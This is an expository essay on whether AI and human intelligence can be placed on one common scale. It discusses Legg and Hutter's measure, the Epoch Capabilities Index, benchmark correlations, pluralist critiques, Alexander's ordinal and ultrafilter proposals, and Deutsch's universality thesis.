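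Legg and Hutter could not say how high a human would score on Υ, their measure of intelligence. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. The more serious difficulty for a common scale is that each environment's weight, 2^(−K), depends on the reference machine, which is the machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

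In a toy example of this effect, agent P has an expected reward of 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent Q has an expected reward of 0.6 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze takes 3 bits, card game 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| Maze takes 5 bits, card game 3 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.131 |

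The agents behave identically in both rows, but their order reverses. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could happen, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

Hutter later helped to prove how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings no reward forever. A permissible set of weights gives this environment 99.9% of the total. Any agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts with the rewarded action and below 0.001 if it starts with the other. Using similar constructions, they move the theoretical agent that tops Legg and Hutter's ranking almost to the bottom of the range, and an agent that does nothing almost to the top.

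Agents can't be ranked by dominance either. Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other. Whenever two agents would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads both into that situation, then rewards one agent's action and punishes the other's, and another environment that does the reverse.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers every measure that, like Legg and Hutter's, gives each environment a non-negative weight and adds up the weighted expected rewards. Under weak technical conditions, each of these measures equals performance in a single, specially built environment, up to a constant factor, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing one test. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that under Legg and Hutter's weights, environments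 of up to 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex.

Mathematics alone does not supply a common scale. A defender of this view can still make the empirical claim that, for existing systems and tasks, different tests agree so closely that any sensible weighting of them ranks the systems in nearly the same order.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

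The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, statisticians wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. An item response model places test-takers and tests on one scale by relating scores to ability minus difficulty. Chess players may know the idea from puzzles that have ratings like those of players. The equation is:

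score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores change around that point.

Suppose α is 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark, because σ(2) is 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. Moving from 2 to 3 units above the benchmark raises the score only from 88% to 95%, so a benchmark separates models poorly once they have nearly mastered it.

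Benchmarks vary a good deal in slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult on its published scale. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only by about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

The method can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose α is 1 for both tests here:

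| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

The middle model is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units harder. The old model is level with the easy test and the new model is level with the hard test, so the new model is 3 units ahead of the old one. The equation also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for the new model on the easy test and about 5% for the old model on the hard one. Anyone with access to the models can check these predictions.

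Ho and colleagues applied this equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, and they estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together to fit those scores as closely as possible. They didn't include release dates or computing power in the equation, but the estimated capability of the best models still rose roughly in a straight line over time. It rose by about 0.55 units a year, which is close to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

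The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. Predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable. But according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If so, the index provides the equal steps that Chalmers's fixed step δ requires, although their equality depends on using the right curve to connect capability with scores.

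### How closely the tests agree

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures what a model can do. They used one for simplicity and to see how well it would work.

Epoch AI measured how similarly models rank on different tests by calculating the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If skill at mathematics were unrelated to skill at coding, we would expect a correlation near zero.

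Factor analyses by other researchers mostly support this view. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The review also describes an analysis of 29 models that produced separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though these correlated with one another. Every correlation that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) could test was also positive.

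Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering only recent models may agree less than its correlations suggest. Newer models, and models trained with more computing power, tend to do better at almost everything. Results on one of its benchmarks range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

Spearman had the same problem with age, because children of different ages differ in many abilities at once, and he used a formula to remove its effect. Suppose two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.73 and each correlates with release date at 0.8, a figure invented for illustration. Removing the effect of release date with his formula leaves a correlation of (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²), or 0.25, so much of a strong correlation could come from release date alone.

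Whether to remove the effect of date depends on what we want to compare. If we are ranking a model from 2020 against one from 2026, the general rise over time is what we want to measure. But if two models came out in the same month, that rise can't make their test results agree, so the choice of tests has more influence on the ranking.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for dimensions of capability beyond a single common scale. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The largest component accounted for about half the variance and had a positive weight for every benchmark he listed. Only one other component stood out, and it was barely larger than those he got from random data of the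 same shape. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, which involve long pieces of work on a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models, which filled the top five places, and Burnham named it "Claudiness".

One component accounts for half the variance in Burnham's data, and most of the rest looked like noise. The data therefore give little reason to replace the single scale with several, though they do give a reason to be careful about small gaps between models from different companies.

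### New methods on old tests

The case for a common scale is strongest when a new method arrives, because the method may raise scores faster but still raises them on the same tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, spread quickly from late 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, all the models that pushed the frontier forward in the following year were of this kind, and someone who had extended the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress. The new method therefore appeared as a faster rise on the existing scale. On that same scale, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an estimated capability of 1.97, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has 2.51.

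On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. If reasoning models had excelled on hard benchmarks and done badly on easy ones, no single value of C would have fitted their scores. The index also tracks an outside measure, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models with such data and checked it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Scores on single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%.

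A defender of this view can therefore ask anyone who expects the next method to break the scale which of today's tests will stop making sense when it arrives.

### Correlation without a common cause

Scores on different tests can rise together without a single ability causing the rise. An expensive car usually has better brakes, seats and speakers than a cheap one because the manufacturer spent more on each of them separately, not because some general quality of the car improves all three.

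Burnham describes two possible worlds in which AI benchmarks would correlate, with roughly the same scores in each. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

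The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, but they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models of the time had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. He suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark of some unusual skill that developers have not trained for and see whether scores on it follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

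The objection succeeds against anyone who infers one cause from the correlations alone, but it is much weaker against the ranking. We can say that one car is better than another in every respect without knowing why good brakes and good seats go together. We do, however, lose a reason to expect the pattern to continue. If developers stopped improving everything at once, unrelated abilities would become less correlated and the single number would fit less well. The objection also weakens Chalmers's fallback argument, in which explosive growth in one capacity, G, raises others with it. If abilities rise together only because developers improve them together, better programming would not by itself bring better biology or better judgement.

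### Putting people on the scale

People provide a harder test of a common scale than language models do, because the models resemble one another in how they work and what they learn from. Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the index in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both patterns, because ARC-AGI would have to be easier than GPQA for people and harder for models. To fit people and models on one axis, the researchers first removed eight benchmarks that humans find easy, so they got a single ranking partly by leaving out tests whose results were inconsistent with it.

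A revised analysis gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one and restored the benchmarks that had been removed. It predicted held-out scores far better than the earlier version. By its estimates, the best AI models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning by late August 2026. They were roughly level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks and still behind human experts on abstract puzzles.

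These estimates are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings and had to assume in advance that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Four of their ten runs also placed the human groups differently. The mismatch is still clear from the raw scores. When a person finds the puzzles easy and the science questions impossible, and a model has the opposite profile, neither is better at both.

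The mismatch may not last. If recent trends continue, the researchers expect models to pass committees of experts on long practical tasks by mid-2027 and the top human performers on abstract puzzles by mid-2028. A model ahead of every human group on puzzles, science and practical work would rank above them however those three abilities were weighted.

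## The view that intelligence has many dimensions and no overall ranking

A model might beat every human group at puzzles, science and practical work, but someone could add a fourth ability at which people still lead, such as threading a needle. Pluralists about intelligence think we could extend the list of abilities indefinitely, and that no fact about minds determines where it should end or how much each ability should count. They conclude that we can compare systems only at particular tasks, not overall.

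This view does not depend on a jump or a new mechanism. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and people are better at nearly everything else. Each would be best at something whether its abilities had appeared suddenly or built up over millions of years. A pluralist can accept that each ability has improved smoothly and still deny that the improvements add up to a rise in one quantity called intelligence.

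### Strange and familiar intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They reject the "linear model", which places narrow AI below humans, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and superintelligence above it. Their objection does not depend on the speed of progress. A prediction of exponential growth in intelligence also relies on the linear model, because a graph of that growth needs a vertical axis on which to place every system.

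Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. One scheme, which they call Model X, lists every kind of cognitive task, gives each a weight, scores a system on all of them and combines the results. It might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. Even the list involves a choice, because mathematics counts once if it is one kind of task but three times if algebra, geometry and calculus are separate kinds.

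Using humans as the standard is still arbitrary, since it favours whatever humans find easy. We learn languages without much trouble but reason badly about abstract propositions, and nobody can calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head. Our plans also work in very few environments, and nearly all of them would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it can't play chess is about as unfair as a dolphin judging our intelligence by our echolocation.

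How much the results of Model X and Model Y differ depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Suppose there are only two abilities, whose scores are equally spread out. Model X gives 80% of the weight to the first ability, and Model Y gives 80% to the second.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Correlation between Model X's and Model Y's results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 |
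| 0.73 | 0.89 |

Scores on Epoch AI's benchmarks typically correlate at about 0.73 across language models, so even these lopsided weightings would rank the models in mostly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept this point, since they say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Their argument is therefore much stronger for comparing people, bats and language models than for comparing one language model with another.

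One proposal is to describe an intelligence by how familiar it is, meaning how closely it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either because it shares neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history. A strange intelligence may be superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, sometimes within a single domain.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers, programs that label pictures, as an example. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gives it an absurd label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this explanation over the critics' view that such errors prove classifiers don't understand what they label. Humans have their own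 blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has broad abilities.

### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she argues that increasingly capable AI will join people, cloud platforms and connected devices in planet-wide networks that develop goals. Her argument begins with what she calls hyperintelligent AI, which may be either a superintelligence or a savant system. A superintelligence exceeds humans in virtually every domain, while a savant system far exceeds them at some things and falls short at others. She counts today's chatbots as savant systems.

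Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. To meet this standard, a chatbot would have to improve where it is weaker than people and get worse where it is stronger. AI could therefore overtake people without ever resembling them, and superintelligence might arrive without a humanlike machine appearing first as a warning.

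Someone who believes in a common scale can accept all of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that every hiker who reaches the top of a mountain must pass three-quarters of its height, but they can take different paths. Similarly, a system could pass through the human level overall with a very unhuman mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Savant systems count against a common scale only if we also accept the argument about weights, according to which the mountain has no well-defined summit.

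### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

Researchers at Google designed a test of questions that people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note that AI has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Yet several leading models fail when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

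The exam has 544 prompts in families of four closely related questions. Each family started with a seed question that was simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly in four tries.

They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The stricter measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, and the same five passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image, according to figures in Rojas (2026), *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than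 with text.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. This fits a strange intelligence with stable weak spots better than it fits general carelessness. All five models scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so the weak spots are not complete gaps.

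The exam is weaker evidence that people are better at easy tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. We don't know how consistent the raters would have been over repeated attempts. We also can't use the exam to estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers chose questions that models had got wrong.

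### Realists and pluralists

The disagreement about a common scale is part of a wider one about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that AI researchers often hold without stating them. Realists believe that intelligence is a single universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many processes, each of which makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

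Oldenburg and colleagues name commensurability as one of the realist's assumptions, meaning that we can compare all forms of intelligence along one dimension or a small set of them. Legg and Hutter assume this when they add up weighted rewards from different environments. But Oldenburg and colleagues say that a realist can believe in an optimal form of intelligence without ranking every system in a single order, because different systems might be optimal with different amounts of time, memory or energy.

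One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work very badly in a forest, where navigating by landmarks is better. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is a description imposed by human observers, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they have different bodies and live in different places. On this view, we could judge each fairly only in exactly its own situation, and then we would only be comparing it with itself.

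This seems too strong. Anyone who says that the ant's method would fail in a forest is already comparing two methods of getting home in the same environment. We could also release an ant and another animal at equal distances from their homes and measure how close each gets. The result would be a meaningful comparison of how well they find their way home, though not of their overall intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version of pluralism avoids this problem because they accept comparisons on individual tasks and object only to combining them.

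Oldenburg and colleagues themselves raise another problem for pluralism. If intelligence is any way of thinking that succeeds in its own setting, every species that has survived is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists should ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. This is sensible, but it still requires comparing systems, and danger is one of the main reasons people want to compare AI with humans.

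When larger models improve on many benchmarks at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at tests that people chose. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) attempts to measure ability without relying on what people find difficult. It asks models to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of an item, in bits, depends on how much information it takes to describe the rule and how many steps it takes to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the search needed, so ten extra bits require about a thousand times as much.

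Hernández-Orallo says this places ability on a ratio scale, from zero to infinity. In a trial with 12 language models, ability on the new test correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the method is sound, it measures the ability to find hidden rules in a fixed unit, and most intelligence tests have no such unit. A pluralist can still ask why finding rules should count for more than seeing or persuading. The number of bits also depends on which language model the tester uses to measure the descriptions, much as Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine.

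### Letting environments vote

Samuel Alexander, whose work on rankings that real numbers cannot measure was discussed earlier, gives a precise method for comparisons like the one between Model X and Model Y. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats environments as voters in an election between two agents. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin.

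Simple majority voting can produce a circular ranking. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with a finite number of voters, any voting method that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator, whose preference always decides the outcome. In Alexander's elections the dictator would be a single environment, and he proves that no single environment is a good test of intelligence. However well an agent does in it, some other agent earns exactly the same reward by repeating the same actions while ignoring everything that happens.

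With infinitely many voters, a dictator is no longer necessary. Alexander defines an electorate as an infinite list of environments together with a rule, called an ultrafilter, that determines which groups of environments are enough to win. One condition on the rule is that if two groups are each enough to win, the environments they share are also enough. This prevents circles, because if A beats B throughout one winning group and B beats C throughout another, A beats C in all the environments the groups share, and so wins. Every electorate therefore puts all agents in a consistent order, with ties allowed.

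Different electorates can rank the same agents differently, and Alexander suggests that they might measure different types of intelligence. For any two agents that behave differently, we could build one electorate that favours the first and another that favours the second. We could build both from the kind of environments that Leike and Hutter used to show that no agent dominates another. On this account, intelligences are hard to rank because there are many possible rankings and no mathematical basis for choosing one.

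The electorates are also useless for ranking real systems, as Alexander acknowledges. In an electorate without a dictator, no finite group of environments is enough to win, so an agent could lose a million tests and still rank higher. Mathematicians have proved that suitable rules exist, but also that nobody can write one out.

### Counting past infinity

Another of Alexander's proposals, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, keeps a single order but has no common unit. It uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω × 2 comes after all of those.

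Alexander uses computer programs to explain the connection with intelligence. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, a program that prints the second program stands for 2, and so on. Continuing like this for a million steps only gets to a million, but someone who notices the pattern can write a short loop that prints every program in the series, and that loop stands for ω. Alexander conjectures that each further leap of this sort takes strictly greater intelligence.

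His formal measure applies to an ideal agent that sits in an empty room forever, listing what it knows. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those it can recognise from their codes. Agents at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on all rank below an agent at level ω, and no finite number of single steps from those levels reaches ω. He also imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but keeps them all less intelligent than itself.

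These examples show how one intelligence can exceed another without any common unit between them. They don't support pluralism, because any two of these ideal agents have a definite order. Alexander himself thinks that true intelligence probably cannot be put in a single order, and compares his measure to IQ, which psychologists use despite similar doubts. An infinite gap in level also doesn't require a new mechanism, since we get from the finite numbers to ω by noticing a pattern, and from ω to ω × 2 by noticing another.

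Alexander uses the measure to argue against an intelligence explosion. He proves that if one agent knows another's code and knows that all of the other's beliefs are true, the first agent has the higher level, because it can use this knowledge to work out an ordinal larger than any the other recognises. If designers always know this about the machines they design, no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The argument is weak when applied to current AI, because developers produce models by training and cannot guarantee that all of a model's beliefs are true. Alexander also notes that two designers could escape the result if each wrote part of a machine and kept that part secret from the other.

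### When one system leads on everything that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most worried about superintelligence, agree that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also accept that abilities can run into bottlenecks and that more computing power will not always produce a smarter machine. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. They think an equally clear gap could open between AI and humans.

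Pluralism about intelligence may offer humans little reassurance. A chimpanzee climbs better than a person, but that does not help it when people decide what happens to its forest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and machines work differently. They may be right, but those advantages could be as little use to us as climbing is to the chimpanzee.

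Chalmers's answer to Dennett, that even a human-centred measure captures something people care about, gives us a reason to choose some weights over others. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system knows what it wants the system to do, so it does not need a neutral list of every possible task. Chalmers adds that the argument for an intelligence explosion might work on a measure that humans did not devise, and that someone could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. But the proportionality thesis must hold for whichever measure we choose, and our caring about an ability gives us no reason to think the thesis holds for it.

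A machine that beat humans at every task might challenge pluralism, but this will almost never happen if the list of tasks is long enough. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of beating people at each of 1,000 unrelated tasks. Its chance of winning at all of them is about 1 in 23,000. A pluralist who may add any task to the list can therefore nearly always find one where people lead, so finding one proves little. It is more useful to ask whether people lead at any task that matters for the purpose at hand.

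If a machine outperforms people at every task that matters for a given purpose, it ranks above them for that purpose under every weighting of the tasks. The weighting then affects only the size of the lead. Suppose people score 4 on each of two tasks, while a machine scores 5 on one and 40 on the other. The machine leads by 4.5 points if the first task has 90% of the weight and by 32.5 points if the second does. Outperforming people at every task would therefore show that Chalmers's AI+ (above human level) had arrived, but not that AI++ (far above human level) had. It also wouldn't settle how later machines rank against one another, since two machines that are both far ahead of people can each be better at a different task.

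## The view that there is one threshold and humans have crossed it

Some writers believe that humans can already do, in principle, every task a pluralist might add to the list. They agree with Teilhard that human thought began with a real break, but they deny that another one lies ahead. They think this break took minds from a limited range of thoughts to an unlimited one, which no later mind can exceed. On this view, AI may think faster and remember more than people, but it will never surpass us in the way we surpass chimpanzees.

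### The universal computer

The idea comes from the theory of computing. In 1936, Alan Turing described simple imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, each following its own table of rules. Most of these machines do a single job, such as adding. Turing showed that one of them can do the jobs of all the others. If we write another machine's rule table and input on this machine's tape, it follows that table step by step and produces the same output.

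A system is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can do anything that any system of a certain class can do. A laptop is universal, apart from its limited memory, and so is a patient person with a rule book, a pencil and plenty of paper. A pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies is not, however fast it runs. The threshold is sharp, and no system in the class can do more than a universal one, because a slow universal computer can eventually do everything a fast one can.

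### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, extends this idea from computing to explanation. He holds that people are universal explainers, able to form any explanation that any mind could form. In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and Deutsch gave a two-part answer.

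The first part of the argument, about hardware, is that our brains are universal computers, so only speed and memory limit the programs they can run. If someone builds a faster machine, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Suppose that love or mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain. That part affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed the same signals could replace it, so a person born without that part could feel love with the device.

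The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, David Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper always have. If the obstacle is something else, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, and so is appealing to the supernatural.

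That reply does not settle the matter, because Rees can believe that everything has an explanation and still doubt that humans could understand all of them. Deutsch's better argument is that anyone who claims a limit should explain what causes it. He accepts limits that come with such an explanation. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method can decide every mathematical question. But an obstacle could exist without our knowing of it, and Deutsch grants that no experiment could refute his theory.

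Universality also depends on the class of things being considered. Ordinary numerals are universal for whole numbers because we can write any whole number with them, but we can't write one half without further notation. A commenter makes this comparison in a LessWrong discussion started by DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer who defends a view close to Deutsch's. Similarly, people may be able to form every explanation of the kinds they know about, but that would not show that there are no other kinds.

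Deutsch expects AI to become universal in a single jump, as he thinks humans did, and he regards any AI that does so as a person. He thinks chatbots that get better at imitating people are not getting closer to universality. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk recorded by Deutsch and Siskin, states that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him in July 2026 on the limitations of language models.

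It is hard to tell from a system's behavior whether it has crossed Deutsch's threshold. When Patel suggested that a cat that works out how to open a door shows a limited form of creativity, Deutsch answered that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program. He said that animals cannot tell stories, which takes the same kind of creativity as forming explanations. Language models do both. Deutsch can call this imitation, but then he needs some other test that people pass and the models fail.

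### Language as a major transition

Evolutionary biology offers separate support for a break. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified a few events in the history of life that changed how organisms store and pass on information. James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), counts eight, including the move from RNA to DNA, the origin of complex cells, the origin of sex, the rise of insect colonies with sterile workers and, last, language. Language lets people pass on what they have learned without waiting for genes to change, so it is a new mechanism in the sense this report uses.

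Miles goes further and argues that evolution can never produce anything much more intelligent than us. He thinks group living keeps most animals below a first ceiling on intelligence, because cleverer primates are better at cheating one another and large groups of them fall apart. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Humans got past this ceiling when shared ideas began to hold together groups of thousands or millions. But in his account, culture then replaced natural selection as the force shaping human behaviour, so nothing pushed intelligence higher.

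This last step is doubtful, because natural selection favours intelligence whenever more intelligent people leave more surviving children, and that can happen in a nation as well as in a tribe. Even if Miles is right, his ceiling applies only to creatures that evolve, and engineers can make machines more intelligent on purpose.

The list of transitions is also poor evidence that the series has ended, since each of the first seven was followed by another. A system that could copy everything it had learned directly into a thousand others would pass on information in a new way, and a future biologist might reasonably count this as the ninth transition.

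### From no concepts to some

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion by considering what humans know. He argues that humans have two things chimpanzees lack entirely: symbolic language, with which we can build sciences, and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have no physics, while we can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A more intelligent mind could make those predictions slightly more accurate, but in his view no such improvement could match the step from no physics to some.

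Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas we already have sciences of mind. The writer Ramez Naam gives the extreme example of a computer built from an entire solar system. We can already work out how much energy it could draw from its star and how long signals would take to reach another such computer. No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about us. But these are facts about the machine's limits, and a person can know the rules of chess and how much power a chess program uses without being able to follow its play.

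Whether a step from zero outweighs every later one depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. If a mind's knowledge goes from 0 to 1 and later from 1 to 1,000, the second gain is 999 times as large as the first in absolute terms, but as a ratio the first is infinite and the second is only a thousandfold. Vinding has good reasons to think that we have less left to discover in physics than we have already discovered, at least about the motion of planets. But those reasons come from physics and may not hold for subjects we understand badly.

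The first science can't happen twice, but we can go from none to some only once with anything, and there may be other things of which we still have none. A commenter replying to DragonGod asks which part of the argument a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant. Darwin's imaginary ape, boasting that it cracked nuts with stones, could have said that nothing would ever match the step from no tools to tools. Vinding could answer that abstract concepts are different because we can use them to describe anything, including whatever comes next, but then his argument depends on Deutsch's.

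Vinding describes a new mechanism but does not think it brought a sudden change. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but nobody around them could teach it. The change took place between early and modern humans, over thousands of years, and owed as much to culture as to biology.

He also argues that humans already span much of the possible range of ability, and uses chess ratings as an example. Beginners are rated about 300, the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. Carlsen's rating is therefore much closer to that of perfect play than to a beginner's, although he would still expect to score only about 1.6% of the available points against a perfect player. However, perfect play sets a limit on chess ability, and nobody has found a similar limit on designing machines or doing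 science.

### More than a lifetime's work

Universality does not determine how long a computation takes. A computer that performs a billion steps a second does in three seconds what would take a person 95 years at one step a second. Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 21 cities there are about 1.2 billion billion possible routes, and a person who checked one every second would need 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

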